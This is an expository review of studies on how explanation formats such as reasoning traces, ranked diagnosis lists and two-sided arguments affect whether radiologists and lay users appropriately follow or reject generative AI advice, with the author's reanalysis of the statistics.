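# Explanation formats and user trust in generative AI advice in specialised fields

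## Trust, reliance and the two kinds of error

An explanation format is the form of the information that accompanies an AI system's answer, such as its reasoning, other possible answers, sources, a statement of how sure the system is, or a coloured alert. The format matters because people now take advice from generative AI in fields where a wrong answer can do real harm. Doctors use it for diagnoses, lawyers use it to find precedents, programmers ask it whether their code is safe, and members of the public ask it whether a rash needs a doctor. Research on explanation formats studies whether the form of the advice helps these people decide well whether to follow it.

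Most of this advice comes from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their answers are fluent whether right or wrong, and readers without training find it hard to tell the difference, as Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024). They took 150 patient questions from a telemedicine site, generated answers with GPT-3 (now several generations old) and had four physicians grade the answers for accuracy. In one experiment, 96 lay readers rated a mix of doctors' and AI answers without knowing who had written which. On a five-point scale for trustworthiness, the doctors' answers got 3.85 and the AI answers that the physicians had graded low got 4.06. The difference was not statistically significant, and the readers were about as inclined to follow the low-graded AI answers as the doctors'. These readers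 were only imagining themselves as patients. A better model would also have produced fewer bad answers, though those would probably be no easier to spot.

Checking the advice is the obvious remedy, but users often have little to check it against. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. Among the answers that made a checkable claim and drew a relevant reply, 31.9% appealed to an outside authority, such as research or experts, while 1.33% contained a web address. (The saved records may lack links that users saw, so the real gap could be smaller.) Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. People also usually ask for advice because they don't know the answer, so they are badly placed to judge the one they get.

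### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the degree to which a user expects the AI's advice to be right, while reliance is the act of following that advice. A user can easily have one without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who does not trust the bank's adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option. Someone else may trust an adviser in general but think the adviser is wrong this time.

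Reliance is appropriate when the user follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Trust is easy to measure with a few questions at the end of a session, but the ratings do not show whether people followed the right advice. This is the main conclusion of *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments. A person may rate a system highly simply because it agrees with them.

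A format that raises trust will probably make people follow more advice, and whether that is an improvement depends on which advice they follow. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 adults hard factual questions, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain more water, along with answers from an invented chatbot. Some answers were right and some wrong, and they came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. An explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, but it also raised agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. (Wrong answers probably started higher because the researchers had picked questions that most people guess wrong.) Links without an explanation raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%. Participants rated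 explained answers as far better justified than bare ones, whether the answer was right or wrong, so the explanations would have looked like a clear success if the researchers had measured only ratings.

Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If an AI is well calibrated, about 80 in 100 of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The same test applies to users' confidence, and explanations can also make that calibration worse. When the chatbot in Kim and colleagues' experiment was wrong, adding an explanation raised participants' confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale, while the share who answered correctly fell from 21.8% to 17.2%.

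### The formats

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes free-text reasons for an answer from the step-by-step reasoning trace that a model produces before it answers. An older form of explanation highlights the input words that most influenced the model's output. Any of these can be plausible without being faithful, meaning that it reads well but does not report what led the model to its answer. A two-sided explanation argues both for and against the answer.

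A list of alternatives gives several candidate answers, such as five possible diagnoses, and leaves the choice to the user. Cited sources are links or references that the user can open. Many systems produce them by retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search finds documents and the model then answers from them. Stated confidence may be a percentage or a word like "probably". An alert is a colour or message that warns that something may be wrong, sometimes without a reason. Documentation describes the system as a whole, including its known failures and the data its makers tested it on. People who read it do so before they get any particular answer.

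### Errors by the AI and errors by the user

Many of these systems look for problems such as tumours, drug interactions or software flaws. They can report a problem that is not there (a false positive, or false alarm) or fail to report one that is (a false negative, or miss). Users can add their own errors by relying on the AI too much (over-reliance) or too little (under-reliance).

| AI's report | Truth | If the user follows it | If the user rejects it |
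|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Problem | Problem found | Problem missed (under-reliance) |
| Alarm | No problem (false positive) | Needless action (over-reliance) | False alarm dismissed |
| All clear | Problem (false negative) | Problem missed (over-reliance) | Problem found by the user |
| All clear | No problem | Case rightly left alone | Needless action (under-reliance) |

A false alarm does not harm the patient if the doctor dismisses it, though it takes up some of the doctor's time. If the doctor dismisses a true alarm, the patient gets no benefit from it. Over-reliance can also cause either kind of harm, depending on whether the wrong advice was an alarm or an all-clear.

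How much a user should trust an alarm depends heavily on how common the problem is. Suppose a tool checks 1,000 cases, 50 of which have the problem, and is right about 90% of the cases with the problem and 90% of those without it. It catches 45 of the 50 problems and misses 5. It also raises false alarms on 95 of the 950 sound cases. Only 45 of its 140 alarms, or about 32%, are true, while only 5 of its 860 all-clears are wrong.

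Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The tool gets 900 of the 1,000 cases right, but a useless tool that never raised an alarm would get 950 right.

People, including doctors, tend to give too little weight to how common something is, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of breast cancer screening. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the mammogram catches 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of women with a positive result have cancer. Physicians asked for that figure often give the 80% detection rate instead.

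The same arithmetic affects how to interpret experiments. If half of the 1,000 cases had the problem, the tool would raise 450 true alarms and 50 false ones, and a user who believed every alarm would be right nine times in ten. Believing every alarm would work well in that experiment but could work badly in a clinic where one case in 20 has the problem. A designer can reduce false alarms by making the tool flag cases only on stronger evidence, but it will then miss more real problems. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each error does, and the harms of a missed cancer and a needless biopsy are hard to compare.

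### Measuring reliance

To see what advice did to a decision, one has to know what the person would have decided without it. Researchers therefore ask for a first answer, show the AI's advice, and then ask for a final answer. The set-up goes back to research on human advice, in which, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts, a "judge" hears an "advisor" and decides what to do with the advice. Schemmer and colleagues built two measures on it:

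- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the user switched to the AI's correct answer ÷ cases in which the user was first wrong and the AI right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the user kept their correct answer ÷ cases in which the user was first right and the AI wrong.

Both measures run from 0 to 100%, and a perfect judge of advice would score 100% on each. Cases where the user and the AI agree from the start do not count, because nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI or on themselves.

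In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, a user working alone answers 70 correctly. The AI gives correct advice in 20 of the 30 cases the user got wrong, and the user switches to the AI's answer in 14 of those 20, so relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 70%. The AI gives wrong advice in 10 of the 70 cases the user got right, and the user keeps their original answer in 6 of those 10, so relative self-reliance (RSR) is 60%.

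| User's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | User right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 80 |

The user ends up with 80 right answers, ten more than they would get alone. But the AI alone also gets 80, so the user would have done just as well by copying all its answers. With perfect reliance the score would be 90, since in ten cases neither has the right answer.

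The final score in this example is 60 + 20 × RAIR + 10 × RSR. Raising RAIR by ten percentage points therefore adds two correct decisions, while raising RSR by the same amount adds only one, because the AI corrects the user more often than it misleads them. A format that makes people follow more advice, whether right or wrong, can raise the total while making them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. That may be fine for film recommendations, but it is harder to accept if the ten cases in the third row are the dangerous ones.

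Simply counting agreement would also make the results look too good. The user ends up with the AI's answer in 74 of the 80 cases where the AI is right (92.5%), but already had that answer in 60 of those 74.

Real experiments show similar losses. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered difficult questions from the American law school admission test, read advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. They were right 36.0% of the time alone and 46.1% after the advice. They would have reached 62.1% by always siding with whichever was right, themselves or GPT-4o, so they got about two fifths of the possible gain. The researchers had arranged for half the advice to be wrong, so these figures don't measure how good GPT-4o is. When the advice argued for an answer without naming it, RSR rose from 44% to 63%, while the study's counterpart of RAIR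 fell from 66% to 58%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Other formats have the opposite effect. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations based only on the features behind the AI's prediction, and a lower RSR than no explanation at all. A single total can hide such differences. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%).

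Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment had a more encouraging result. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and half of them saw the words that had most influenced the AI. RAIR was 38.9% with these words shown and 29.6% without, a difference that only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. RSR hardly differed (71.9% and 69.5%), and trust ratings were nearly the same in both groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of seven. A trust questionnaire alone would have missed the format's effect on behaviour.

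Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by its outcome. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time, is unsure, and follows an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the AI is wrong that time, the person has over-relied by an outcome-based definition, though it is hard to see what else they should have done. Fok and Weld would rather call reliance appropriate when the user follows whichever party is more likely to be right. Their objection is reasonable for single decisions, but over many cases RAIR and RSR still show whether a format helps people tell good advice from bad, which is what a comparison of formats needs to measure.

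### The verification argument

Fok and Weld also offer a theory of why explanations so often disappoint. They argue that an explanation helps with a decision only as far as it lets the user verify the answer, and that it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes the AI's inner workings.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. The AI says that there is a way through, and the user has to accept or reject this. Without an explanation, the user must either trust the AI blindly or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the user can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. If the question is instead which of three exits is closest, a path to one exit is not much help, because the user can't see whether the other two are further away. Fok and Weld expect that the user would need the shortest paths to all three. The usefulness of a kind of explanation can therefore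 depend on the question. Even in the simple maze, a drawn path can only confirm the AI's answer, because a faulty path doesn't prove that there is no way through.

Highlighted text varies in the same way. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to show that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to pan the film.

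To support the theory, Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments and asked whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The explanation allowed verification in five of them, and the team did better in all five. In the 24 where it did not, the team failed to do better in 21, and in the other three, people did as well with the AI's answer and a confidence score as with the explanation. The split is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were out, and five successes are not many. Most of the tasks were also predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which no explanation could let anyone check in advance.

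The other experiments fit the theory only partly. In Schemmer and colleagues' study, highlighted words raised RAIR even though they cannot prove a hotel review fake. But participants did not do significantly better with the AI than alone, so the result does not contradict the strict claim about teams. Kim and colleagues' links are better evidence for Fok and Weld, because they give the user something to check and reduced agreement with wrong answers. But when links came without an explanation, participants opened a link in only about 28% of cases.

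Verification also takes knowledge, because a user has to recognise a correct answer, and a specialist can do this where a layperson can't. This calls for caution about the experiments so far, since 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay participants. If Fok and Weld are right, a link to a court ruling should help a lawyer who opens and reads it, and a paragraph of reasoning about an X-ray should help a radiologist only if it points to something visible in the image.

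## Radiologists shown a bare answer, a list of diagnoses or step-by-step reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three explanation formats on 101 radiologists in the United States, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, and typed the diagnosis in their own words. The cases came from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and about 80% needed only textbook knowledge.

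The researchers randomly assigned radiologists to four groups: 24 worked without AI, 24 saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, 30 saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, and 23 saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. All the advice came from an early 2024 version of GPT-4, and the researchers did not correct its mistakes. Newer models have since surpassed that version.

### One case in three formats

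One patient was a 59-year-old woman with four days of pain and inflammation in her right eye, which had been blind for several years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket, many masses in the liver, swollen lymph nodes and diseased vertebrae. The correct diagnosis was uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye's pigmented middle layer. Spitzer and colleagues print GPT-4's advice on her case in each format.

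| Format | Instruction to GPT-4 | Diagnosis | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | Diagnose the patient | Metastatic cancer, probably from the right eye, possibly a choroidal melanoma (a kind of uveal melanoma) | A few lines that repeat the scan findings |
| Ranked list | List and explain diagnoses | Metastatic carcinoma, orbital lymphoma, orbital pseudotumor, orbital sarcoma, sarcoidosis | A sentence or two on each |
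| Step-by-step reasoning | Diagnose and explain step by step | Metastatic ocular melanoma | Six points on the symptoms, scans and history |

The list leaves out melanoma. The bare answer is correct, though it includes more than the diagnosis. Across all the cases, the bare answers averaged 63 words, the lists 209 and the step-by-step reasoning 189.

The reasoning in this case gives the diagnosis first and then the steps, so it is a justification of the answer rather than a reasoning trace that led to it. The steps mostly restate the written description and mention nothing that a radiologist could find only in the images. One point has the heading "Pathological Confirmation", but the description mentions only that surgeons removed the eye, partly to get tissue for diagnosis. It does not include a pathology result that would confirm the diagnosis.

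### Accuracy and adherence

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate in their diagnoses than those who worked without AI. The gains from the bare answer and the ranked list were smaller and could be due to chance, since their 95% confidence intervals include zero. Accuracy with step-by-step reasoning was also 7.2 points higher than with the bare answer (interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points higher than with the list (3.2 to 16.3).

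Spitzer and colleagues counted a radiologist as following the AI if the radiologist's diagnosis matched the AI's. For the list, they used the first diagnosis. They reported the figures separately for sound and faulty explanations, so most cells in the last two columns hold two numbers.

| Format | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | AI alone correct | Correct advice followed (sound / faulty explanation) | Wrong advice followed (sound / faulty explanation) |
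|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% | 90.1% / 81.2% | 25.0% / 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% (first place), 80% (anywhere) | 87.7% / 75.0% | 63.3% / 80.0% |
| Reasoning | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% | 90.8% / 94.0% | no such cases / 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw a list of diagnoses accepted a wrong first diagnosis at least twice as often as radiologists who saw a wrong diagnosis in either of the other formats. Yet the three groups rated the advice about equally helpful.

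### Whether reasoning helped radiologists catch errors

Spitzer and colleagues think the steps let doctors judge whether the AI is right, so they follow good advice and override bad advice. *Medical diagnoses* (2026), a press release from LMU Munich, where several of the researchers work, gives the same explanation and adds that short answers and lists without explanations can create misplaced confidence.

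Radiologists apparently rejected wrong advice more often with step-by-step reasoning than with a list of diagnoses, but not more often than with a bare answer. They followed wrong advice 30.4% of the time with reasoning, and 25.0% or 30.6% of the time with a bare answer. The reasoning ran to nearly 200 words, while the bare answer was a few lines that mostly repeated the case.

When the diagnosis was right, the radiologists followed it 94.0% of the time with faulty reasoning and 90.8% of the time with sound reasoning. The two figures come from different cases, so the small difference between them means little. If the radiologists had been checking the steps, faulty ones should also have made them more doubtful. Perhaps they recognised a correct diagnosis and paid little attention to the argument for it, which would be sensible but would mean that the argument was not what helped them.

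Part of the gain probably came simply from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to explain itself step by step changed its answers as well as their presentation. It got 16 of the 20 cases right with reasoning, 15 with a bare answer, and 13 with a list of diagnoses, counting only the first one listed. One more correct answer in 20 can raise the accuracy of doctors who follow the advice by up to five percentage points, which could account for most of the 7.2-point lead that reasoning had over the bare answer.

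Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. They first used a statistical model to adjust for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, and step-by-step reasoning still did better than both the bare answer and the list. This is the best evidence for their view. But GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats, and the adjustment cannot account for some mistakes being easier to spot than others.

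They then kept only the cases in which GPT-4 had been equally right or equally wrong in every format. Radiologists were right on 94.0% of these with reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the bare answer and 77.6% without AI, and reasoning had no significant advantage. The percentages imply that only eight of the 20 cases remained. Since nearly everyone with AI advice got these cases right, GPT-4 was probably right in all eight. If so, the comparison suggests that the format matters little when the advice is correct, but it doesn't test whether reasoning helps doctors catch errors.

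Nobody recorded what the radiologists thought before they saw the advice, so there is no way to calculate RAIR or RSR. The adherence figures may therefore include radiologists who reached the same wrong diagnosis as the AI on their own. This could have inflated the figures for the list if its wrong first diagnoses were mistakes that doctors often make anyway. Metastatic carcinoma, for example, is a natural guess for a patient with masses in the eye socket and the liver.

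I am fairly confident that the ranked list did badly in this experiment. I am less sure that reasoning is better than a bare answer, because the groups were small and the advice differed in quality. I am even less sure that reasoning works by exposing errors.

 

A study of chest imaging suggests that better explanations can persuade doctors to accept AI advice whether or not the advice is correct. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues had ten readers diagnose 100 cases with AI suggestions. GPT-5 made some of the suggestions from radiologists' written descriptions (76% correct), and GPT-4o made others from the images themselves (27% correct). Higher-quality rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept wrong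 ones (odds ratio 1.71). The second effect would raise a 50% chance of accepting a wrong suggestion to about 63%.

In one of Song's cases, the AI mistook a tumour of the lung's lining for a synovial sarcoma. Its rationale scored four out of five for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, the AI correctly suggested mucormycosis, a fungal infection, with a rationale that scored five. Three of the five readers had started with a wrong diagnosis, and all five ended with the right one. The researchers did not assign good and bad rationales at random, so differences between the cases may explain part of the effect. Still, the pattern is consistent with Kim and colleagues' experiment with the public, in which explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers.

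### Doctors who do worse than the AI

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of Spitzer and colleagues' groups, so the radiologists lost accuracy by overriding it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a similar result from a trial by Goh and colleagues. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, and their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

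Rejecting correct advice becomes the larger problem as the AI improves. If an AI were right in 95 of 100 cases, and doctors still followed 91% of its correct advice and 30% of its wrong advice, they would reject eight or nine correct diagnoses and accept one or two wrong ones. Spitzer and colleagues therefore suggest that a ranked list may suit more accurate models, even though it performed poorly.

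### Why a list might mislead

The list's poor result is surprising, because doctors routinely list possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a set of named options looks complete. A doctor who sees five diagnoses may choose among them and not think of a sixth.

The idea comes from 1978 research by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues on fault trees, which are diagrams of the possible causes of a failure. People who saw a diagram of reasons a car might not start were slow to notice that major causes were missing. Spitzer and colleagues argue that a longer list makes this illusion of completeness stronger.

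The case of the woman with the eye tumour shows how this might happen. GPT-4 gave reasons why lymphoma, pseudotumor, sarcoma and sarcoidosis were each less likely. That made metastatic carcinoma seem the most likely diagnosis, but elimination only works if the correct diagnosis is among those considered.

This theory does not apply to every case where the list put a wrong diagnosis first. The correct diagnosis came first in 13 cases, came second in three, and was missing in four. When it came second, a doctor could have believed the list was complete and still chosen correctly, so any errors there would have more to do with trusting the ranking. The last three places never held the correct diagnosis, so a list of two would have been just as accurate and perhaps less likely to look complete. However, every list had five entries, so the experiment did not test whether length matters.

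Spitzer and colleagues also blame the lack of explicit reasoning behind each option, but this is hard to reconcile with their example, which gives a short justification for every diagnosis.

Lists can work better in other settings. AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* reports an experiment in which Severin Schramm of the Technical University of Munich and colleagues gave 12 doctors 40 brain MRI scans. The doctors described what they saw and named three possible diagnoses. GPT-4.1 then suggested possibilities based on their descriptions, and the doctors could revise their own diagnoses.

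| Doctors | Correct diagnosis among their three, before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 43.2% | 62.6% |
| Radiology residents | 59.6% | 74.4% |
| Neuroradiologists | 83.1% | 87.5% (not a significant gain) |

These doctors committed to their own diagnoses first, which may have kept them from considering only the AI's options. They also had an easier task than Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists, because they could give three answers. Schramm and colleagues tested no other format, so step-by-step reasoning might have helped just as much.

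### Experience

In Schramm and colleagues' experiment, the least experienced doctors gained most, partly because they had the most room to improve. Spitzer and colleagues did not find that specialists benefited less. In cases that matched a radiologist's specialty, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 13.0 points over no AI, close to the 12.2 points for the whole sample. The bare answer added 7.9 points and the list 3.7, but neither gain was significant. Among the 57 general radiologists, reasoning clearly beat the list, but its lead over the bare answer narrowly missed significance. Many radiologists counted as both generalists and specialists, so the two groups can't be cleanly compared. Still, if reasoning worked by letting doctors check it against what they know, one might have expected specialists to gain noticeably more.

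Experience may matter more when the advice is wrong. The standard evidence is an older experiment on automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

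| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The figures show that experts are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how often it misleads them in a real clinic.

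The suggestions in that experiment were bare categories, yet Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists rejected most wrong bare answers. The task may explain the difference. A BI-RADS category is partly a matter of degree, so a radiologist can probably accept a neighbouring category more easily than the wrong disease. The same format can therefore pose quite different risks in different tasks.

Later studies also suggest that expertise helps. In Song and colleagues' study, more expert readers were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54). *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found a much stronger protective effect of further training (odds ratio 0.09). The size of that effect is very uncertain because the sample was so small.

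The remedies Dratsch proposed in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) included showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making users feel accountable for their decisions. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* casts doubt on another possible remedy, pointing to the evidence in the image. It reports a 2024 study in which physicians appeared to rely too much on AI when it pointed to a specific area of an X-ray. This is a problem for Fok and Weld's verification argument, because a doctor can easily check a marked area but evidently won't always check it properly.

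### Doctors given deliberately wrong advice

Since 2025, researchers have also planted errors in language models' advice to see whether doctors notice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half got the original recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

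Physicians with the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). The rate of correct top diagnoses was also 18.3 points lower with the flawed advice, after adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, so if the flawed advice did harm only in the three cases with planted errors, the differences in those cases were about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the AI.

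The course did not fully protect these physicians from flawed AI advice. It may still have helped, but the trial cannot show whether it did because, as Sánchez notes, there was no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

The problem is not unique to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and the advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels.

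An AI can also mislead readers by failing to flag a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests a limit to what explanations can do, because an AI that overlooks a tumour gives the reader no explanation of it to check.

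A second trial with planted errors tested a way to make doctors more careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each score was the average of ratings from three different language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw the benchmark figure and the case-by-case ratings together, the trial cannot show which of the two helped. The ratings seem more likely to have helped, since doctors can't use a general accuracy figure to tell which three recommendations are wrong.

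## Reasoning traces and arguments for and against an answer

Radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues benefited most from step-by-step reasoning, but GPT-4 also gave better diagnoses in that format, so the explanations may not account for the whole benefit. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) avoided this problem by drawing every group's answers from the same pool and varying only what accompanied them.

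The participants were high-school graduates, and the problems came from India's entrance exam for elite engineering colleges. The researchers wanted people who knew enough physics, chemistry and mathematics to follow an explanation but not enough to work out the answer. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

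There were five groups of 25 people:

- **Answer only.**
- **Full trace:** the answer and the whole reasoning trace that R1 produced before it.
- **Summary:** the answer and a summary of the trace in under 250 words. Commercial chatbots usually show something like this instead of the full trace.
- **One-sided explanation:** the answer and an argument that it is correct. A second model, DeepSeek V3, wrote these arguments afterwards, for right and wrong answers alike.
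- **Two-sided explanation:** the answer, reasons it might be correct and reasons it might be incorrect, with up to 250 words for each side.

One problem asked for the integral of x² cos x ÷ (1 + eˣ) between −π/2 and π/2. R1 correctly answered π²/4 − 2. Its trace is long and repeatedly goes back to check earlier steps. The trace correctly describes only x² cos x as symmetric, but the summary wrongly describes the whole expression that way. The one-sided explanation is a tidy derivation. In the two-sided explanation, the case against the answer lists slips that someone might make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 for one part of the calculation, which would give π²/4 + 2, another of the answer options. Readers who can't do the integral can't rule that slip out, so they are left with a reason to doubt a correct answer.

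### What the participants accepted

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

- False trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted.

The percentages imply that the answer-only group accepted 58 correct answers and 52 wrong ones, so its false trust was 52 ÷ 110, or 47.3%. If R1 had made fewer mistakes, this figure would have been lower even if participants had been no better at spotting them, so it helps to look at correct and wrong answers separately.

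| Format | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference, in points | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers, whether right or wrong, and that only the two-sided explanation really helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table only partly supports this.

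The trace did not make people accept more wrong answers. They accepted 54.0% with it and 54.2% without it, while their acceptance of correct answers rose by 14.6 points. The one-sided explanation did raise acceptance of wrong answers, but only by 3.8 points. False trust was highest in the answer-only group, so every kind of explanation lowered it, although the paper's introduction reports that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it. (A footnote concedes the point about the answer-only group and puts it down to the participants' limited knowledge.)

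The "only condition" claim also leaves out the summary. People who saw a summary accepted more correct answers (66.0% against 60.4%) and fewer wrong ones (51.0% against 54.2%) than the answer-only group. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers was as large with the trace as with the two-sided explanation.

### How much could be chance

The two-sided explanation did have the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, 7.3 points below the answer-only group. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and the percentages for these two groups fit 96. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is then

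√(0.542 × 0.458 ÷ 96 + 0.469 × 0.531 ÷ 96) ≈ 0.072, or 7.2 points.

The observed gap is about one standard error, and researchers usually want about two before they rule out chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7 points in favour of the bare answer to 21 points in favour of the two-sided explanation. A study would need about 730 wrong answers per group, or more than 180 people, to have a good chance of detecting a real gap of this size.

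The same calculation gives stronger support to the results for correct answers. The trace's gain of 14.6 points has an interval of about 2 to 28, and the one-sided explanation's gain of 13.6 points has an interval of about 1 to 27. These intervals only just exclude zero, and the calculation treats one person's four answers as independent, so these results are not secure either. Still, the experiment's best-supported finding is that traces and one-sided explanations helped people accept correct answers, which is almost the opposite of the paper's warning.

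The best format would also depend on how often the AI is right. When half the answers were wrong, participants judged 60.4% of them correctly with either the trace or the two-sided explanation. If the AI instead got 90 of 100 answers right, and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would judge about 72 answers correctly with the trace and 66 with the two-sided explanation. They would judge 90 correctly by accepting every answer. An argument against the answer does more harm as the AI improves, because the answer is more often correct.

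### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

Before they saw the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. Each cell below gives the share of answers they judged correctly, followed by false trust.

| Format | "I know" | "I might with time" | "I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% / 29.2% | 47.4% / 51.0% | 46.7% / 54.3% |
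| Full trace | 63.6% / 33.3% | 61.7% / 41.3% | 58.9% / 43.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% / 21.4% | 51.8% / 44.9% | 57.0% / 48.1% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% / 33.3% | 61.0% / 37.3% | 51.2% / 53.6% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% / 28.6% | 64.0% / 35.7% | 56.7% / 45.9% |

People who said they knew the solution did best when shown only the answer, presumably because they could compare it with their own. The figures in the first column are tentative, though, since the 61.5% for two-sided explanations appears to come from only 13 judgments.

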